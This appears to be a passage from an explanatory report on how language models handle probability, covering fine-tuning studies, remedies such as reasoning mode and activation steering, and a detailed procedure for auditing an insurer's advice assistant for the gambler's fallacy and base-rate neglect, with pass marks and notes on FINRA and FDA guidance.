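| Weather, both separately | −13.6 | −15.9 | −12.3 |
| Weather, both in sequence | −13.6 | −0.8 | −12.2 |
| Patients, beliefs only | −7.9 | −2.5 | −3.7 |
| Patients, decisions only | −3.5 | −18.0 | −7.3 |
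| Patients, both separately | −6.9 | −15.3 | −8.9 |
| Patients, both in sequence | −7.6 | −4.2 | −11.4 |

Better probabilities did not reliably lead to better decisions. After training on beliefs alone, the weather model stated much better probabilities, but its decisions in separate conversations improved only slightly. Training on decisions alone made the model choose much better when asked directly, but its stated probabilities hardly improved, and the benefit shrank when it had to state a probability first. Sun and colleagues suggest that it learned to go directly from the evidence to an action.

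On the weather and patient problems, training in sequence worked well only when the stated probability was already in the conversation. Training on beliefs and decisions separately worked with or without it, so it is the safest choice for an assistant whose users may ask for either a risk or a recommendation. On the tables of past cases, including the stated probability mattered less. The three designs that included a reward for beliefs lowered total regret by 3 to 5 points either way, while training on decisions alone lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

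Some of what the models learned transferred to new decisions. Gains from training on four cost thresholds carried over to five others. Gains from training on decisions, either alone or with separate training on beliefs, also carried over to patient cases that added a third option, deferring the decision. Llama 3.1 8B showed broadly the same pattern as Qwen. But the researchers trained a separate version for each kind of problem, so the results don't show whether training on weather problems would improve advice to patients.

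### Learning from a Bayesian reasoner

A model can also learn by imitating a program that applies Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to a simulated user with hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and learned which one the user preferred. The Bayesian program started with 624 possible sets of preferences, all equally likely, and after each of the user's choices ruled out the sets that would have led to a different choice.

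The researchers trained two versions of each of three open models from 2024. One version learned to recommend the flight the user preferred, and the other learned to recommend the program's best guess, which was often wrong in early rounds. The models trained only on flights, but the researchers also tested them on recommending hotels and real products from an online shop. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B after five rounds, where random guessing would give 33%.

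| Task | Original model | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The Bayesian program itself reached 81% on flights. The other two models showed the same order on every task, although the advantage of Bayesian guesses was only 3 points for Qwen 2.5 in online shopping.

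The program's guesses teach a model better than the right answers do, even though they can be wrong, because they are the best answers the evidence supports. In the first round, nobody could work out the right answer from the evidence, so for the model it is partly noise, like the single outcomes in Levy's experiment. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that imitating these guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain and keep updating.

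*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what the trained versions of Gemma had learned. The version trained on Bayesian guesses chose the same option as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When the version trained on Bayesian guesses was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the program's last.

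The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the model's activations, the numbers it passes from layer to layer. When they replaced these estimates in the version trained on correct answers with those from the other version, its recommendations improved but were still worse than the other version's. The other version therefore seems to have learned both to estimate preferences better and to use those estimates better.

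These tasks all involve learning someone's preferences, so they provide little evidence about how models reason about streaks or rare diseases. In the main experiments, the program also treated all sets of preferences as equally common, so there was no unequal base rate for a model to neglect. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes how untrained models often respond as if everyone wants the cheapest option. This crude base rate can be useful. When 500 real people replaced the simulated users, the untrained models did well after one round because many people's preferences were predictable, but they did not improve afterwards. The versions trained on Bayesian guesses did improve, and in some model families they overtook the untrained versions.

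### Remedies that need no retraining

Most people who use a model cannot retrain it, but they can change how they ask or what they do with the answer. The table lists the measured effects of several such changes. The studies used different models and tasks, so the gains are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or side effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode | GPT-5.4 Mini's regret with three features fell from 6.0% to 1.1% of the maximum | Slower, longer answers | Sun and colleagues |
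| Code for the arithmetic | Gemini 2.5 Pro matched a Bayesian program | Needs a tool and a correct description of the problem | Filbry and colleagues |
| Warning about biases | Accuracy on judgement questions fell by 4.4 points | Made the errors worse | *CogBias* |
| Asking for an analysis of uncertainty | Calibration gap fell from 37 to 34 points | More than twice as many tokens | Damani and colleagues |
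| Median of five answers | Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.179 | Five times the computing | Turtel and colleagues |
| Separate model that estimates confidence | Calibration gap fell from 37 to 7 points | A second large model, and a gap of 24 points on new kinds of question | Damani and colleagues |
| Changing activations | Biased answers to judgement questions fell by 28% | Up to 19 points lost on other tests | *CogBias* |

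The evidence for reasoning mode and code is strongest on problems that supply all the numbers. But reasoning can make a model follow a poor method more closely. With five features, reasoning halved GPT-5.4 Mini's total regret but doubled its belief loss, from 1.4% to 2.9%. When reasoning, the model seems to have relied, like GPT-5.5, on the few past cases with exactly the same features. Measured against the share among those cases, reasoning reduced its belief loss from 3.4% to 1.1%.

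A simpler step is to ask for a probability before asking for a recommendation. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen3-8B made better decisions when its stated probability was already in the conversation. Stating the probability first helped the model act on its estimate but could not correct a wrong estimate.

Prompts that warn about bias have a poor record. The instructions in *CogBias* made three models from 2024 less accurate on judgement questions about base rates, irrelevant starting figures and money already spent, though the same kind of instruction greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list. A more specific instruction can work better. When Nadkarni and Omar told models to prioritize base rates, the models chose the vivid but less likely disease half as often.

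Recalibration adjusts probabilities after a model states them. If events that a model rates at 90% have happened 70% of the time, a program can replace 90% with 70%. This can correct general overconfidence, but it cannot repair base-rate neglect when the base rate varies. Suppose a model ignores prevalence and always gives 89% after the positive screening test. In a clinic where 10% of those tested are ill, a program would replace 89% with the correct 47%. If the clinic then started screening a group in which 1% are ill, the program would still give 47%, although the correct answer would be 7.5%.

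*CogBias* tried to remove biases from two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, by changing their activations. The researchers compared each model's activations under a prompt that encouraged a mental shortcut and one that discouraged it, then subtracted a multiple of the average difference while the model answered new questions. Llama lost less than 1 point on 25 other tests, but Qwen lost 19 points on average when the researchers targeted judgement biases.

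The subtractions probably did not remove anything specific to those biases. Subtracting a random direction worked almost as well, with a reduction only 1.6% smaller, and a direction calculated for one family of biases worked about as well on the others. The prompt meant to discourage judgement biases also told the model that earlier examples of similar situations do not reliably predict what will happen. Forecasters need such examples to find a base rate, so pushing a model in this direction could make base-rate neglect worse, and the study's combined score for judgement biases would not show this.

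## Auditing an advisor for probability errors

An insurer that wants to offer its customers an assistant for questions about savings and health needs to test it directly, using questions with known answers. Published experiments are a poor guide to how the assistant will answer because they used other models, prompts and settings. Existing test suites cover streaks and base rates too thinly for this purpose, and US guidance from 2025 and 2026 leaves the choice of tests largely to firms.

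### Procedure

1. Write down the process and the correct answer before asking anything. Samanta and colleagues prepared three descriptions of their coin task: a fair coin, a coin with an unknown bias, and simply "coin flips". After five heads, the chance of another is 50% for the fair coin. For the coin with an unknown bias it is 6/7, or 86%, if every bias was equally likely at the start. The third description has no single correct answer, so an audit should not use it.
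2. Change one factor at a time, such as the length of the streak or the prevalence of the disease, and keep everything else the same.
3. Ask for a probability in one conversation and a recommendation in another, because a model can state the right risk and still recommend the wrong action.
4. Ask many times and in many wordings.
5. Use the settings that customers will get, including the hidden instructions, temperature, tools and reasoning mode. Repeat the audit when any of these changes.
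6. Run the scoring program on invented answers that contain a known fallacy, to check that it detects the fallacy and gets the direction right.

The settings an auditor requests do not always take effect. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, sent questions to four reasoning models from 2025 through a shared gateway, with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of its calls, and Qwen3 did so in 52%. An audit should therefore record how many reasoning tokens each answer used.

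### A streak test

The auditor tells the assistant that a coin is fair, lists the latest tosses and asks it to guess the next one. Half the lists end in a streak of heads and half in a streak of tails, and the streaks are one, three, five or eight tosses long. The auditor records a guess that differs from the streak as a reversal and one that matches it as a continuation.

Averaging results from streaks of heads and streaks of tails cancels a preference for either word. If an assistant predicts a reversal 30% of the time after heads and 80% of the time after tails, the average is 55%, so it leans slightly towards reversals and strongly towards the word "heads". Samanta and colleagues had models answer A or B and swapped which letter meant heads, which also cancels a preference for one letter.

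A very strong preference for one word can still hide the fallacy. Suppose an assistant would reverse 62% of the time without a preferred word, but favours heads by 55 to 1. If the two tendencies multiply the odds, it nearly always guesses heads, so its average reversal rate is only 51%. Coloured balls or invented symbols may work better than heads and tails for such an assistant.

The number of guesses needed depends on the smallest bias that matters. A reversal rate of 45% would be a slight lean towards continuation. To distinguish it from 50% with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference of this size), the auditor needs

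n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

independent guesses. The same number would detect a rate of 55%. Separate conclusions about each streak length require about 780 guesses per length.

Asking the same question 780 times at temperature zero does not provide 780 independent guesses, since the answers will be nearly identical. Repeats at higher temperatures may also be related, because a particular wording can push all of its answers the same way. If answers to the same wording have a correlation of 0.1, then 39 wordings with 20 answers each are worth only

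780 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 270

independent answers. Using each of 780 wordings once avoids this loss.

Kraishan's study used 12,350 model calls but only 30 questions, five for each of six biases. One of these was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced the average pull in all five anchoring questions, but with so few questions the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

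An auditor cannot tell from guesses alone how large a model's probability error is, because the model may almost always name the outcome it rates as only slightly likelier. The auditor should therefore also ask for the probability, which for a fair coin should be 50% after every streak. If the stated probability of a reversal rises with the length of the streak, that is much better evidence of the gambler's fallacy than a single guess. If the auditor asks how much to stake on red at roulette, the recommended amount should always be zero.

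### A base-rate test

For the base-rate test, the auditor describes the same positive screening result each time and changes only the prevalence of the disease. If the screening test is the one from the earlier example, a positive result should multiply the odds of disease by 8, whatever the prevalence. The table compares the correct answers with those of an invented assistant.

| Prevalence | Log odds of prevalence | Correct answer | Log odds of correct answer | Assistant's answer | Log odds of assistant's answer |
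|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | 7.5% | −2.52 | 25% | −1.10 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 47% | −0.12 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 30% | −0.85 | 77% | 1.23 | 65% | 0.62 |

The log odds of the prevalence rise by 3.75 from the first row to the last. Under Bayes' rule, the log odds of the answer should rise by the same amount, but the log odds of the assistant's answer rise by only 1.72, which gives a slope of 1.72/3.75, or 0.46. As in Jhang's study, the correct slope is 1, and a slope near 0 means base-rate neglect.

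A test at 10% prevalence alone would have missed the problem, because the assistant's answer of 50% is close to the correct 47%. The assistant gives too little weight to both the base rate and the evidence, and at that prevalence the two errors nearly cancel. A line through its answers has a height of about 1.0 at 50% prevalence, where the prior log odds are zero, so the assistant multiplies the odds by about 2.7 instead of 8.

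A second series should therefore keep the prevalence fixed and change the false-positive rate. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) credits Grether's 1980 work with using separate weights for prior odds and evidence. People can get both weights wrong. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) found that people's stated odds were pulled towards even odds and that they also overreacted to informative signals. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) adds that people may neglect how common a cue is as well as how common the outcome is. For example, a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia if many people without pneumonia also cough.

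Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log odds, so the auditor could replace them with 0.5% and 99.5% for the calculation and report how often the original answers occurred.

### Harder versions of the same questions

An assistant may pass these tests because it recognises a textbook problem. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, recent models averaged 96% on 50 standard exercises but 59% on 20 that tend to mislead intuition. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest on the second set, at 84%. Accuracy also fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised famous puzzles.

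One test disguised the Monty Hall problem, in which a player picks one of three doors and the host opens another to reveal a sheep. Normally the player wants the car and should switch doors. In the disguised version, the player wants a particular sheep, and the host, who can't tell the two sheep apart, reveals the other one. The host is certain to reveal that other sheep if the player has picked the wanted sheep, but only 50% likely to if the player has picked the car. The player's first choice therefore has a 2/3 chance of being right, so the player should stay. Several models still recommended switching.

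A new story can make a problem harder as well as less familiar, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that the model relied on memory. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of how models revise conclusions, uses invented words such as "Kitylu" instead of a new story. An auditor could change only the name of the disease in the question to an invented one.

Another version omits the prevalence. A good assistant should ask who took the test, or state the prevalence it assumes. If it just answers 80%, the auditor can calculate the prevalence that answer implies. With a likelihood ratio of 8, the implied prevalence is 33%, which is far too high for most screening programmes.

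The auditor should also ask the questions late in a conversation, after a series of reported wins or losses. The remarks about hot and cold results in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* came up during repeated play, and a single question might never have revealed them. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, found that models with high scores on fixed medical questions often failed when a program altered the cases over several turns. The program kept changing its approach until the model failed or the attempts ran out, so the results show ways models can fail but don't measure how often they do so with ordinary patients.

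Finally, the audit should have the user assert the fallacy, with a control version that attributes the same opinion to a stranger, as in *BASIL*. In the study of probability exercises, a wrong number typical of human bias reduced accuracy by 11%, and adding a fallacious justification written by the researchers reduced it by 7%. A wrong answer from another model reduced it by 34%, so the audit should include mistakes made by real models. It should also include users who are right, because otherwise an assistant that contradicts everyone would pass.

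### Existing test suites

The largest public collection of bias tests does not cover the gambler's fallacy, the hot-hand fallacy or base-rate neglect. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models on its 30,000 pairs of questions about 30 biases in management. They mainly chose biases that management publications mention often. *CogBias* describes the collection as covering base rates, but the list of biases does not support this. The *CogBias* finding that warnings made judgement answers worse is therefore weak evidence about base-rate neglect.

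The closest test concerns conservatism, or changing one's mind too little. The model reads three arguments for option A and a conclusion that A is better, then three arguments for option B, and rates which it prefers. A paired question reverses the order of the options. Since the arguments come without probabilities, Bayes' rule gives no exact answer to compare with the rating.

Most of the scores compare the answer to a control question, a₁, with the answer to a version designed to trigger the bias, a₂:

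score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means a human-like bias. On a seven-point scale, moving from option 2 to option 1 scores 0.5, while moving from 7 to 6 scores 0.14, although both are one step. Noise is another problem. A program that answered at random had an average score near zero, but the average size of its scores, ignoring direction, was 0.54. That was higher than for any of the 20 models.

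Some questions also count a sensible choice as a human error. The loss-aversion test offers a choice between a sure gain and a gamble with an even chance of winning a larger prize or losing an amount equal to the sure gain. The prize must be more than twice the sure gain, but the gamble is worth more on average only if the prize is more than three times the sure gain. A model could therefore count as loss-averse for choosing a sure $100 over an even chance of winning $250 or losing $100, although the gamble is worth only $75 on average.

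Kraishan reused 30 pairs from this collection and found that seven newer models mostly moved in the opposite direction from people, which would make a checklist of human biases the wrong one for auditing them. The scoring may explain much of this result. Malberg and colleagues subtract the answer to the triggering version from the control answer, while Kraishan subtracts in the opposite order and seems to use the same k. A human-like shift would then get a negative score. This alone would not explain why anchoring still came out in the human direction, unless anchoring is scored differently, which Malberg and colleagues' formula allows. Kraishan's advice to look for errors in both directions is sound whether or not the scoring explains the result.

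Zhou and colleagues include questions on base-rate neglect and the gambler's fallacy from questionnaires designed for people, so models may have seen them in training. They score the answers for accuracy, so a wrong answer could be base-rate neglect, a misreading or an arithmetic slip. The published materials can also be unclear. In a February 2026 version of their paper, Bini and colleagues print a logic puzzle about four cards under the caption for their gambler's-fallacy question.

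*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) gave each of 45 models 27,500 prompts at each temperature, but built them from 220 templates, so the prompts may be less varied than their number suggests. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) tests nine biases after a user has made biased remarks, which is closer to real advice. It gives a biased choice 1 point, an ambiguous one half a point and the correct one none, so it can't measure how far a probability is from the right answer.

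Newly written questions at least reduce how much a model can rely on memory. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could reconstruct missing parts of test questions. The models succeeded much less often with new questions, including some on personal finance, than with questions from existing benchmarks.

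### What regulators ask for

In the United States, brokerage firms answer to FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. Its 2026 oversight report, dated 9 December 2025, has a separate section on generative AI (Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), FINRA suggests testing these tools for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, then monitoring them with output logs and records of the models used. FINRA presents the report as a resource for compliance. It creates no new legal obligations (GRC Report, *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*).

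Under existing rules, a chatbot's answers may count as communications that a firm must review and keep, as Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms' use of GenAI*. Those records would be useful for an audit. But a firm could check its assistant for accuracy without testing how its answers respond to a changed base rate or a streak.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the final guidance on which medical programs fall outside the US legal definition of a medical device. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), one condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. To review a stated risk, they would need to see the prevalence and test error rates behind it. According to a summary by the training provider CITI Program, software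 intended to advise patients or caregivers counts as a device, and the guidance calls for information about the data used, the results of clinical validation and known limitations.

A validation study in one population could still miss base-rate neglect, as the single question at 10% prevalence did. Neither FINRA nor the FDA appears to require a test that varies the base rate or one in which the user asserts a fallacy. The FDA guidance also gives little help in deciding which recommendation is correct. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only clinically appropriate option.

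### Pass marks based on the cost of errors

How far the slope can fall below 1 depends on what people do with the answer. In the earlier screening decision, treatment made sense only above a risk of 20%, and the correct risk at a prevalence of 1% was 7.5%. If the assistant weighs the evidence correctly but gives the base rate a weight of a, its answer stays below the threshold only if

a × (−4.60) + 2.08 < −1.39, which means a > 0.75.

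With a threshold of 10%, the minimum slope rises to 0.93, so a single pass mark for every use would be too strict for some decisions and too lenient for others.

The harm from each mistake also determines how many recommendations the auditor should check. Needlessly treating someone with a 7.5% risk adds 0.125 to the expected harm, and failing to treat someone with a 47% risk adds 0.27. Suppose the insurer will accept an average of 0.001 in avoidable harm per case. It can then tolerate the first mistake in 0.8% of such cases and the second in 0.37%. If an auditor finds no mistakes in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. To pass, the assistant would need about 375 cases at the 7.5% risk with no needless treatment, and about 810 at the 47% risk with no missed treatment. A small test that found no statistically significant bias would not show that the error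 rates were this low.

The remaining tests could use these pass marks:

| Test | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin after a streak | States 50% every time | The prompt gives the answer |
| Roulette after six losses | Recommends a stake of zero every time | Every bet loses 2.7% on average |
| Missing prevalence | Asks for it or states an assumption in at least 95% of cases | The user can't check a risk without it |
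| User asserts a fallacy | Recommends the same action as without the assertion | The assertion is not evidence |

The insurer should require the assistant to pass each test separately. An assistant that gives dangerous advice about a disease could still get a high average score by answering hundreds of questions about coins correctly.
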